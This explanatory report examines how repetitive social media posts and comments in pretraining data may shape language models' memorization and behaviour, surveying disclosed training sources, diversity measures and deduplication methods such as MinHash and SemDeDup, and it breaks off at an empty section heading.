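# How low-diversity social media text in pretraining shapes model dispositions and memorization

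## Why would social media text in training change a model?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of existing writing. For several of the largest models, this collection includes posts and comments from social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and X. These messages are short and often formulaic, and many differ from others by only a word or two. Developers also now often train a model on the same text several times, because computing power has grown faster than the supply of good new writing.

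Either practice could change the finished model. A model may learn little from near-identical comments after the first few thousand, and it may store some of them word for word. It may also pick up the commenters' tone and behavior. No published experiment varies platform text, its diversity, the number of repeats and the model's design together, so any answer has to draw on separate lines of research, most of them about other kinds of text.

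### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In models that also handle pictures and sound, as Meta explains in its general statement on training data, a token can also be a piece of an image or some milliseconds of video. The model takes in a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that did come next and computes the loss, which for a single token is

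loss = −ln p(actual next token, given the tokens before it).

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.61 if it gave it one in a hundred. The program averages the loss over a batch of text and adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the average. The parameters, also called weights, are the billions of stored numbers that determine the model's output. A full training run repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

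The simplest reason to expect social media text to change a model is that the training loss weights all tokens equally. A token from a comment under a holiday photo counts as much as one from a physics textbook, so the larger the share of comments, the more the weights adapt to predicting them. But once the model predicts a stock phrase almost perfectly, the loss on it is close to zero, and the next thousand copies barely change the weights, although they take as much compute as any other text. Neither point proves that the model gets worse at physics. A large model can learn to write like a commenter after a photo caption and like a textbook after a theorem, and experiments are needed to measure how much the first habit affects the second.

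An epoch is one complete pass over a training set. If the set holds U unique tokens and the model processes T tokens in total, the repetition rate is R = T/U, so three passes over 30 trillion tokens give a T of 90 trillion and an R of 3. "Unique" here means that the developer has counted each stretch of text in the set once, even though the set may contain the same greeting a million times. Platform text can therefore repeat a good deal within the first epoch, and R does not include that repetition.

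Too much repetition can lead to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training text but gets worse on new text of the same kind. Developers detect this by holding some text back from training and checking whether the loss on it (the validation loss) rises while the training loss falls. Memorization is the storage of particular training sequences in the weights, beyond what general knowledge of the language would predict. A model that completes a stranger's name with the right telephone number has memorized it, but completing "happy birth" with "day" doesn't count, because knowing English is enough to predict it. A model can memorize a much-copied paragraph verbatim without overfitting. Its validation loss can keep falling because one paragraph hardly affects an average over trillions of tokens.

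Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer it or continue with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for its own attempts, and finally preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. These stages typically use far less text than pretraining, but they act directly on the model's tone and behavior, so a habit learned from social media text reaches the assistant's users only if it persists through post-training.

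Whether a model is dense or mixture-of-experts also matters. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so its active parameters (those it uses for one token) are a fraction of its total parameters.

### Which developers train on platform text

Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick are the clearest disclosed case of training on social media text. Their technical description, or model card, is on the same page as the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). It lists the training data as publicly available data, licensed data and information from Meta's products, including "publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook and people's interactions with Meta AI", the company's chatbot. Meta pretrained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens of text and images and Maverick on about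 22 trillion, with a data cutoff of August 2024. Both are mixture-of-experts models with 17 billion active parameters; Scout has 109 billion parameters in total and Maverick has 400 billion.

Meta discloses neither the share of platform text in Llama 4's training data nor the number of epochs, and neither can be worked out from the published totals. Meta's announcement put the overall data mixture at more than 30 trillion tokens. If the mixture held exactly 30 trillion and Scout trained on nothing else, Scout's average repetition rate would be about 1.3. But the mixture could be larger, and Meta added specialized datasets in a later phase it calls mid-training. Maverick's 22 trillion tokens amount to less than one full pass over the mixture. Even if the average were known, the rate for platform text could be very different, since a developer can run an encyclopedia through a model five times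 and use only a tenth of the available comments.

The *Meta Transparency Report*, an outside review by Stanford CRFM, a university center that grades AI developers on openness, gave Meta no credit for data composition by domain. To earn credit, a company would have to state the proportions of its data that come from sources such as social media, news and code. The entries on how Meta processes its data give equally little detail. Meta says in a general statement that its cleaning may include removing duplicates, but it doesn't describe the method or define a duplicate.

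Meta's privacy pages, as quoted by Stanford CRFM, refer to both public posts and comments. The comments matter because they are probably the most formulaic text. When Meta extended its training to European users in May 2025, the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) described the material as all public information on adults' profiles, including comments, captions and content from past years. That extension came after Llama 4's cutoff, so it applies to Meta's later models. Meta says public content from its products helps models to be "contextually aware" and to act in line with people's expectations. The company thus expects platform text to shape how its models behave, but it has published no measurement of the effect.

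For newer models, the main evidence comes from the training content summaries that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish on a standard form. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, a 2026 model, again lists publicly shared Instagram and Facebook posts. SpacexAI's (formerly xAI's) *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists "X social media posts" in the pretraining text, along with scientific writing, legal documents and source code. SpacexAI states that it leaves out posts by users who have opted out. Neither company states what share of the training data these posts make up or how many epochs they were used for.

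OpenAI and Google name no social media platform in their public summaries of training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), unnamed partners, and "community and general-interest sites" among the crawled sources. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, mentions educational, government, legal and research websites. Yet Google has had a license to train on the discussion site Reddit since 2024, at $60 million a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *谷歌与出版商关系生变* (2026). A platform's absence from these summaries is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on its text. The license doesn't establish how much Reddit text went into Gemini, either.

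The EU disclosure forms are partly responsible for the lack of detail about training data. Maynard notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the top size band starts at 10 trillion text tokens and has no upper limit, so Gemini 3 Pro falls in the same band as an open model with three billion parameters. Providers also omit information the form requests. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by an AI accountability group in Dublin, found no provider that had named the specific websites it crawled. It also cited Reddit's 2025 lawsuit accusing Anthropic of scraping user comments to train its Claude models. Simpson (2026) reports in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI has sued to block a California law that requires a high-level summary of training datasets.

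Access to Reddit is also unsettled. According to 金融界, Google and Reddit were negotiating a renewal in July 2026 while Reddit's executives discussed cutting off Google's access for AI. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that Reddit announced no new data licenses with its results that summer, and MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that the company will close its old public data interface by March 2027. Meta and SpacexAI don't have to negotiate this kind of access, since their platforms belong to them or to a sister business, and they have the most obvious incentive to rely on platform text.

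### An argument about Instagram comments

Two commenters described the problem in April 2025, within days of Llama 4's release, in *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, a thread on the LessWrong forum. The first wondered why Meta had not trained a larger model. Meta had previewed a third model, Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters and nearly two trillion in total, but the commenter thought Meta's hardware could have supported about 750 billion active parameters.

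Such a model would have needed more text than Meta appeared to have. By the commenter's estimate, a dense model makes the best use of its computing budget at about 38 tokens per parameter on Meta's data. A mixture-of-experts model that activates one eighth of its parameters needs roughly three times as many, or about 120 tokens per active parameter. With 750 billion active parameters, that comes to 90 trillion tokens, three times Meta's apparent supply. The commenter thought this was feasible because the 90 trillion could be "the same 30T tokens repeated 3 times". The run was hypothetical, and nothing in the thread shows that Meta repeated its data this way.

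The second commenter objected that the evidence for repeating data came from experiments very different from Behemoth's training. Muennighoff and colleagues, who published the experiments in 2023, used at most 178 billion unique tokens, about 170 times fewer than Behemoth's 30 trillion, and models of up to 9 billion parameters. Those models were dense, and in a mixture-of-experts model some experts might overfit sooner. Above all, the experiments used filtered web pages and code. The commenter argued that training twice on a Wikipedia paragraph must be worth more than training twice on posts by Instagram models and the comments under them, which are often "as like as two peas in a pod".

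The first commenter replied by restating the 2023 result that a model trained for four passes over a random quarter of a dataset reached about the same loss as one trained once on the whole dataset. Three passes should therefore be nearly as good as three times as much new data from the same source. The commenter conceded that poor text might lose its value faster at ten or twenty repeats, but stood by the forecast for three. The forecast covered only loss, and the commenter thought it much harder to say whether a lower loss would bring noticeable gains.

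The two commenters were partly answering different questions. The first compared repeated text with new text from the same distribution, while the second compared Instagram with Wikipedia. Both can be right, because a second pass over Instagram comments may help nearly as much as a first pass over new ones, even if neither helps much. Low diversity could even narrow the gap, since a new batch of comments that repeats the same formulas adds little. But it could also make repetition harmful after fewer epochs. If a phrase occurs a thousand times in the dataset, three epochs expose the model to it three thousand times, so an R of 3 badly understates the repetition. It isn't obvious which effect would dominate. The second commenter also had to assume that platform text made up a large part of Behemoth's data, which Meta has never disclosed.

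### What would settle it

Part of the dispute is about how closely social media posts and comments resemble one another. Resolving it requires measuring that similarity with a stated metric, including how much remains after a developer removes duplicates. If little remains, the "peas in a pod" objection is already much weaker before training starts.

A second group of questions concerns repetition. How many epochs can a model train on ordinary text before further passes stop lowering the validation loss? Is that number smaller for less diverse text, and smaller still in a mixture-of-experts model, where each expert receives only some of the tokens? The thread combined these questions, but an experiment can vary the number of epochs, the diversity of the text, or the architecture while holding the other two fixed. Memorization needs separate tests because a model can have a good validation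 loss and still have memorized posts, including personal ones.

The remaining questions are about dispositions, meaning stable tendencies in how a model responds across many prompts. Platform text might weaken a model's reasoning or alter its persona, the character it presents through its tone, views and traits. It might also encourage sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Loss does not measure any of these, and the released Llama 4 assistants are poor evidence about them. According to its model card, Meta used post-training to make Llama 4 sound more natural and less preachy, and suggested that developers give it instructions describing it as "companionable and confident". If Llama 4 seems chatty, a user cannot tell whether the cause is Instagram text or Meta's tone training. To separate the two, researchers need models that differ only in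 their pretraining text, tested both before and after post-training.

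## How repetitive is social media text, and how can that be measured?

The complaint that Instagram comments are all alike conflates five properties that a set of comments can have: exact copies, near-copies (including templates that people fill in with a different name or link), a narrow vocabulary, a narrow range of topics, and short texts. These properties often occur together, but a collection of haiku can be short without being repetitive, and ten thousand weather alerts can share one template without any two being identical. The properties may also affect training differently. For instance, exact copies add to the hidden repetition that R leaves out, while short posts give a model little practice in using distant context.

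### A measure for each property

Exact copies are the easiest to count:

duplicate rate = 1 − (distinct posts / all posts).

A set of 100 posts with 90 distinct texts has a duplicate rate of 10%. Because a single changed character makes two posts distinct, researchers often replace usernames and links with a standard placeholder before counting.

To find near-copies, a program can compare the n-grams of two posts, an n-gram being a run of n consecutive words:

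overlap = n-grams found in both posts / n-grams found in either post.

Another option is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other. Comparing every pair is slow, since a million posts make about 500 billion pairs. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes n-gram diversity, a score for a whole corpus that is faster to compute. For each n from 1 to 4, it divides the number of distinct n-grams by the total number, then adds the four ratios. A score close to 4 means hardly any run of words recurs.

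For vocabulary, the simplest measure is the type-token ratio, V/L, where V is the number of distinct words and L is the total number of words. Word entropy also takes into account how evenly a text uses its words:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the text that consists of word i. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, illustrate the difference with ten-word texts in a language of two words. The type-token ratio is always 0.2, but the entropy is 0.69 if both words are equally common and 0.33 if one of them fills nine of the ten places. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, turn entropy into a redundancy score, 1 − H/ln V, which is zero when all words are equally common.

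Both vocabulary measures ignore word order, but a language model's loss depends on it. A corpus of long stock phrases can therefore have high word entropy and still be easy for a model to predict.

The compression program gzip takes order into account. It replaces a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size.

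A higher gzip compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) means more repetition. Copies, templates and a narrow vocabulary all raise the ratio, so it is a quick check of overall repetition but a poor way to tell these causes apart. Gzip can also miss copies that are far apart in a large corpus, because it searches only the preceding 32 kilobytes.

Measuring the range of topics requires embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, starts from a table K of the similarities between all n texts, with 1 for identical texts and 0 for unrelated ones. Dividing K by n and taking its eigenvalues λᵢ gives

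Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The result is an effective number of different texts. It equals n if all the texts are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same.

A more common choice is the average distance between pairs of embeddings, but it barely changes once a corpus is moderately diverse. If a large corpus is split evenly among unrelated topics, going from ten topics to twenty raises the average dissimilarity only from about 0.90 to 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 such measures on simulated data and Wikipedia texts. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the texts covered them, and how different the topics were. Several alternatives beat average distance on all three, and Graph Entropy did best overall.

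Length can be measured by counting tokens, but it distorts most of the other scores. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports a gzip ratio of 2.62 for a sample of full news articles and 2.37 for the first three sentences of the same articles. A higher ratio means more repetition, and the full articles score higher because longer texts contain more repeated strings. A fair comparison between tweets and books therefore needs samples of equal length.

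### Ten tagged comments and ten varied ones

Suppose ten people comment on a photo by writing "gorgeous" and tagging two friends, as in "gorgeous @anna @ben", and nobody tags the same friend as anyone else. Ten other comments read as follows:

- The bus to the airport is late again.
- Is it safe to eat the rice cold?
- My cat is in the garden.
- The vote was a win for the union.
- I lost my keys in the snow.
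- Is the battery in the phone new?
- It is a sad song.
- The goal was offside.
- I paid the rent to my sister.
- The museum is free on Monday.

If each tag counts as a word, the tagged comments have 21 distinct words out of 30, a type-token ratio of 0.70. The varied comments have 40 out of 66, or 0.61, because words such as "the" and "is" recur. By this measure, the tagged comments are more diverse. The exact duplicate rate doesn't distinguish the two sets, since it is zero for both.

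For the Vendi score, suppose an embedding model gives each pair of tagged comments a similarity of 0.9 and each pair of varied comments a similarity of 0.1. With ten texts and a constant similarity s, the table has one eigenvalue of (1 + 9s)/10 and nine of (1 − s)/10. For the tagged comments these are 0.91 and 0.01, which gives a score of 1.6, equivalent to fewer than two completely different comments. For the varied comments they are 0.19 and 0.09, which gives a score of 9.6, equivalent to nearly ten.

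Replacing each tag with a placeholder would remove most of the disagreement. The type-token ratio of the tagged comments would drop to 0.07 and their duplicate rate would rise to 90%. But the Vendi score can mislead too. If a program copied each varied comment a hundred times, the score would stay at 9.6 because each comment's share of the total would be the same, even though 99% of the posts would be duplicates.

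### Copies and near-copies on Twitter

Most of the published measurements come from Twitter (renamed X in 2023). *Just Another Day on Twitter* (Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues, 2023) collected all 375 million tweets from 24 hours in September 2022. Of these, 50.7% were retweets (which repeat another user's post), 24.2% were replies, 4.3% were quotes with a comment added, and 20.8% were original tweets. Copying can be more common during a crisis. *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13* (2020) counted 11% as original in a stream of 206 million tweets about COVID-19 from spring 2020.

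Retweets are easy to remove because Twitter labels them, but text that people copy by hand is harder to find. *Extracting actionable information from microtexts* (2020) attributes most near-duplicate tweets to people using the same quote, sending the same message or sharing the same news article. A few accounts copy on a large scale. *Duplicating Deceit* (2025) identified 514,958 duplicate tweets from 4,938 accounts, an average of more than 100 per account. But the study chose accounts that had already copied misinformation in India, so its figures are weak evidence of how much ordinary users copy.

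In *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024) examined 20 research datasets, 18 from Twitter and two from the Chinese platform Weibo. Exact copies made up between 0 and 8% of posts, with a median of about 0.3%. Removing near-copies as well brought the median loss to about 10%, and the loss reached 29% in one Weibo dataset. These rates don't represent whole platforms, since five of the datasets had reportedly been deduplicated already, and the most repetitive ones usually came from keyword searches, which gather posts about the same event. The cutoff for near-copies was a Levenshtein distance of 20, measured in single-character edits. This is strict for a paragraph but loose for a short reply, since fewer than 20 edits turn "so cute" into "happy birthday".

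Tao, Abel and colleagues found a similar gap between exact and near copies in *Groundhog Day* (2013). They labeled 55,362 pairs of tweets that were relevant to the same search, and judged 2,745 of them to be duplicates in a broad sense. Of these, 1.89% were exact copies and another 9.51% differed only in hashtags, links or usernames. Almost half shared a core message but added different opinions or details, as when two people report that a band has split up and one adds "Oh well". About a fifth of the search results were duplicates by this definition. Removing only exact copies would leave nearly all of them in place, although a model might still learn something from the different reactions.

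Automated accounts add to the repetition, but it is unclear by how much. Pfeffer and colleagues ran a bot detector on the 40 million accounts active that day and found that nearly 20% behaved more like bots than people. The share of tweets that came from bots could be quite different, because 0.44% of accounts produced half of all tweets. The first minute of each hour also had 15.5% more tweets than the minute before, probably because of scheduled posts. The data predate ChatGPT's release by two months, so they can't show how much text on the platform now comes from language models.

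Without retweets, Twitter is not obviously more repetitive than the web. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) cites earlier estimates that 30% of web pages are near-duplicates, though "near-duplicate" means something different for a page than for a tweet. Wikipedia is less repetitive because it is designed to have only one copy of each article.

### Vocabulary and length

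Tweets as a whole have a varied vocabulary. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues compared 1.8 billion words of English tweets with 2.6 billion words from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. The type-token ratio was 0.0016 for the tweets and 0.0012 for the books, and the tweets also had higher word entropy. Part of the gap in the ratio comes from corpus size, because vocabulary grows more slowly than text. The study's growth rates imply that a sample of the books as small as the tweet corpus would have a ratio of about 0.0014. Slang, abbreviations and misspellings help explain the rest, and they make a corpus more varied by these measures without making it more informative. All the tweets in the study carried a location, which only 0.5% of tweets did on the day that Pfeffer and colleagues studied.

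Individual users have a much smaller range of words. In *The Evolution of Language in Social Media Comments* (2024), Di Marco, Loru and colleagues analyzed about 300 million English comments from eight platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. Most people used no more than ten distinct words across all their comments in a dataset, largely because most rarely comment. The researchers also found that over the years comments have become shorter on most platforms and poorer in vocabulary, but less repetitive by a gzip-based measure. So even in real data, whether comments are becoming more or less diverse depends on the measure. The measures may disagree partly because shorter comments give gzip less to compress.

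Tweets are very short. In a sample of a million tweets from 2021 to 2023, the median length was 30 tokens, and 99% had no more than about 100 (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*).

### Reddit posts are a different kind of text

*Dolma* (2024) describes an open training corpus of three trillion tokens, about 80 billion of them from Reddit. Its curators discarded comments shorter than 500 characters and opening posts shorter than 400. At roughly four characters per token, 500 characters is 125 tokens, so well over 99% of tweets would have been too short to pass the filter for comments. The curators also removed comments with fewer than three net votes, along with identical documents, partly to get rid of "copypasta", blocks of text that users paste across the site as a joke. The final subset comes from at most 378 million posts, so the average post has at least 210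 tokens.

This subset contains very little of the kind of text the LessWrong commenter had in mind. Long Reddit posts and discussion threads are far more varied than captions and short replies, because explaining a broken gearbox or a family dispute takes more than stock phrases. This is a judgment based on the nature of the text, since none of these studies applies the same measure to threads and captions, and none covers Instagram. Even if threads are more varied, they aren't necessarily the best format for training. Dolma's curators trained small models on Reddit text in several formats and got better results from separate posts than from joined threads, possibly, they suspected, because the joined threads were artificially formatted.

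### How much comment text survives web curation

Pretraining data can also include comments from ordinary websites, such as the discussion below a news article. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of this text reaches a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and detected comments on 3.4% of them. In a simulation, converting the pages to plain text preserved 71.9% of comments. Language, quality and other filters then kept 7.2% of the pages with natural comments.

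Multiplying the last two figures gives a survival rate of about 5% for pages with comments. Those pages make up roughly 0.18% of pages in the crawl. The true share could be higher, because the scan looked for known comment systems and may have missed sites that built their own. The filters also keep or remove whole pages, so a good comment is lost if the article above it fails.

Meta and SpacexAI can avoid most of these losses by taking posts directly from the platforms' databases, so how much their models train on short comments depends mainly on how the companies filter them.

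## How are duplicates removed, and does this work on short posts?

Deduplication, the removal of exact or near copies, is one of the main filters that developers apply to a training corpus. Researchers designed the usual methods for web pages, which are usually hundreds of words long. Some of these methods also work on posts and comments, but MinHash, the standard way to find near-copies, almost never detects two short posts that differ only by one word in the middle.

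Removing duplicates is difficult partly because "duplicate" can mean several things. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build better training sets, distinguishes exact copies of whole documents, documents that differ only in a header or footer, and documents that have plenty of unique text but share boilerplate with many other pages.

### Exact copies and shared passages

The simplest method is exact hashing. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and identical texts always get the same code. A program computes each document's code, looks it up in a table of earlier codes, and drops the document if it finds a match. It never compares documents pair by pair, so it can handle billions of them.

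Exact hashing misses copies that differ even slightly, so developers often clean the text first. *TimeLMs* (2022), which trained a series of models on tweets, lowercased each tweet and stripped its punctuation before looking for copies. Cleaning helps a lot on short posts. If a placeholder replaced each username, exact hashing would keep only one of the ten tagged "gorgeous" comments from the previous section. Even after cleaning, it would not remove a copy with one changed word.

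Another method finds passages that two documents share, even if the rest of the text differs. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) joined a whole dataset into one long sequence and built a suffix array, an alphabetical list of every ending of that sequence. For the word "banana", the list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The neighbors "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word. A program can find every repeated passage in a corpus by comparing each entry only with the next. If two documents shared at least 50 tokens in a row, the researchers deleted the passage from one of them and kept the rest.

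The 50-token minimum excludes most tweets. The median tweet in the sample from Xing and colleagues is 30 tokens long, so at least half are too short to contain a 50-token passage, and two identical copies of one would both stay. Lee and colleagues ran into this problem with the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of single sentences from news sites, 90% of which had fewer than 50 tokens. With a much lower minimum, such as ten tokens, the program would start cutting greetings and idioms out of otherwise original posts.

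### How MinHash finds near-copies

MinHash estimates the n-gram overlap between two documents. Researchers call the n-grams shingles in this setting, so "Happy birthday to my best friend" has two five-word shingles, "happy birthday to my best" and "birthday to my best friend". For documents with shingle sets A and B, the overlap is also known as the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

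To estimate J, the program applies a hash function to every shingle and keeps only the smallest value for each document. Two documents get the same smallest value with probability J, because every shingle in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the two values match only if that shingle is in both documents. One comparison gives little information about J, so the program repeats the step with many hash functions and stores each document's smallest values as its signature.

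Comparing every pair of signatures would take too long. A technique called locality-sensitive hashing avoids this by dividing each signature into b bands of r values and comparing only documents that agree on all the values in at least one band. If two documents have similarity s, they agree on a given band with probability s^r and fail to agree on any band with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance of detecting the pair is therefore

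P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used five-word shingles and 14 bands of 8 values to build FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens of English web text. With these settings, the chance of detecting a pair of documents is 56% at a similarity of 0.7, 92% at 0.8 and 98.8% at 0.85. The program groups matching documents into clusters and keeps one at random from each. Two documents that don't match each other can be in the same cluster if both match a third.

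### One changed word in a 12-word post

Suppose one person posts "We waited three hours in the rain and the band never came", and another posts the same sentence with "snow" instead of "rain". Each post has 12 words and therefore eight five-word shingles. Five of the eight contain the changed word, so the posts share three of 13 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.23. With FineWeb's settings, MinHash would detect such a pair with probability 1 − (1 − 0.23^8)^14, or roughly one in 9,000.

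The same edit in the middle of a longer text is much easier to detect:

| Length of text | Shingles shared | Similarity | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 words | 3 of 13 | 0.23 | 0.01% |
| 20 words | 11 of 21 | 0.52 | 8% |
| 39 words | 30 of 40 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 100 words | 91 of 101 | 0.90 | 99.97% |
| 500 words | 491 of 501 | 0.98 | almost 100% |

The position of the edit also matters. If only the last word differs, the 12-word posts share seven of their nine distinct shingles, and the chance of detection rises to 87%. MinHash can catch many posts that differ only in a name or link at the end. But a comment of four words or fewer has no five-word shingle, so the program needs a separate rule for it.

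Adding hash functions makes the problem worse. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 of them, in 450 bands of 20. This setup separates pairs above and below the cutoff more cleanly, but the two concert posts are far below it, so their chance of detection falls to about one in 12 billion.

Shorter shingles would help. With single-word shingles, the posts would share 10 of 12 different words, and FineWeb's bands would catch about 98% of such pairs. However, single-word shingles ignore word order, so "the dog chased the cat" would count as a copy of "the cat chased the dog". *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes a set of multilingual corpora, uses five-character shingles and requires a similarity of at least 0.8. The concert posts would reach only about 0.73, so both would stay.

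Comparing word counts directly may work better for tweets. *Extracting actionable information from microtexts* describes a program that represents each tweet as a list of features and removes one of any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The concert posts would score 0.93 if the features were plain word counts. These comparisons take a lot of computation, so the program sorts a large collection into buckets, removes near-duplicates within each, shuffles the remaining tweets and repeats the process until it finds no more near-duplicates.

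### Comparing meanings, and weighting instead of deleting

Methods based on embeddings can find copies that share few words. The best-known is *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023). According to NVIDIA's documentation for its own version, the program computes an embedding for every document and groups the embeddings into clusters. It then measures the similarity of each pair within a cluster and keeps one document from each group of pairs above a threshold. Clustering reduces the number of comparisons, to about one pair in a thousand if a million posts fall into 1,000 equal clusters.

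Abbas and colleagues removed half of a set of captioned images with little loss of performance, but this is only indirect evidence about text. In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) applied the same method, SemDeDup, to web pages that had already gone through MinHash. They still found dense clusters of near-identical text, such as Nike advertisements generated from one template. Their own method, D4, first runs SemDeDup and keeps 75% of the documents. It then clusters these again and discards the most typical ones, which are closest to the center of each cluster. The best configuration kept a quarter of the original documents. A model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on this selection needed about 20% fewer training steps to match one trained on random documents, and its average accuracy on 16 tasks was 2% higher.

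Which posts are removed depends on the similarity threshold. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on small models for phones, describes a threshold of 0.92. Together with exact hashing, it removed 11.6% of tokens, mostly where datasets derived from Common Crawl overlapped. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a web corpus, criticizes fixed thresholds such as 0.95 and uses a weighted vote for pairs between 0.90 and 1.00. The ten "gorgeous" comments in the earlier example had an assumed similarity of 0.9, so neither fixed threshold would remove any of them. A lower threshold could merge short comments that share a topic but disagree, such as "great match" and "terrible match". The best threshold may also depend on the model, since *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that texts with the same meaning become more redundant as models become more capable.

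A developer can also keep every document and sample the repetitive ones less often. He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, trained a simple statistical model to estimate the probability of each token from the three before it. They defined the commonness of a document x with N tokens as the geometric mean of these probabilities:

p(x) = [P(w₁) × P(w₂) × … × P(w_N)]^(1/N).

Taking the geometric mean cancels the effect of length, so a comment and an article are comparable. The researchers sorted documents into 20 groups by commonness and gave group k a sampling weight of

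W_k = C × (1/p_k)^T,

where p_k is the commonness at the group's boundary, C makes the weights add up to one, and T controls how steeply they fall. They set T so that the largest weight was about ten times the smallest.

Models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 36.8% on 12 tasks after training on the original web text, 37.4% with ordinary deduplication and 38.6% with weighting. The comparison is slightly confounded because the ordinarily deduplicated corpus had also lost its short documents. The model trained on that corpus did better than the weighted one on two tests of factual knowledge. Weighting has the advantage for comments that it needs no cutoff between copies and originals, but it also reduces the weight of "happy birthday to you" when a thousand people have written it independently.

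### The case for deduplication

Much of the case for removing duplicates rests on the 2021 study by Lee and colleagues. They searched four English datasets with MinHash, followed by a check that the matching texts differed by few edits, and with the suffix-array method:

| Dataset | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated passages | Validation documents with a near-copy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
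| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% | 4.60% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% | 14.35% |
| One Billion Word Benchmark (news sentences) | 4.86% | 0.76% | 4.92% |
| Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% | 0.72% |

C4 and RealNews had already gone through deduplication, yet one 61-word sentence about wedding design still appeared 61,036 times in C4, and the largest cluster of near-copies had 250,933 members. Many of the near-copies in C4 and Wikipedia were computer-generated pages that differed only in names, places or dates. The suffix array found very little duplication in the news sentences, which shows how much the choice of method matters for short text. The 4.86% from MinHash is probably too low as well, for the reason the concert posts illustrate.

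The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. A token counted as copied if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that appeared verbatim in the training data. After one epoch, the copied share was 1.93% for the original data, 0.19% after MinHash and 0.14% after suffix-array removal. The study is known for this roughly tenfold reduction. After two epochs, the shares were 1.57%, 0.26% and 0.17%, so the reduction from MinHash had shrunk to about sixfold.

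Models copied far more when prompted. Given the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training document, the model trained on the original data reproduced the continuation almost word for word over 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data also copied duplicated documents more often than unique ones, so some repetition remained after deduplication.

The 50-token definition limits what these results imply about social media, since a model could reproduce a 30-token tweet in full without increasing the measured share of copied text. Other work supports the general link between duplication and memorization, including a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, and an experiment with chats and emails by Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*.

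Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text, as measured by perplexity (e raised to the average loss, so lower is better). Perplexity stayed about the same on validation pages that had no copies. On Wikipedia, suffix-array removal lowered the larger model's perplexity by almost three points, while repeated runs of a smaller model varied by about one point. The models trained on deduplicated data did worse only on validation pages with near-copies in the original training data, where the model trained on that data had an unfair advantage because it had seen the near-copies.

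Overlap between training and validation data can distort results considerably. An earlier model, Transformer-XL, had a perplexity of 10.1 on benchmark sentences with near-copies in its training set and 23.6 on unique ones. The risk is greater with short comments, because a randomly held-out "happy birthday" almost certainly has copies in the training set. A low validation loss on such comments would partly reflect memorization.

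### When removing more makes a model worse

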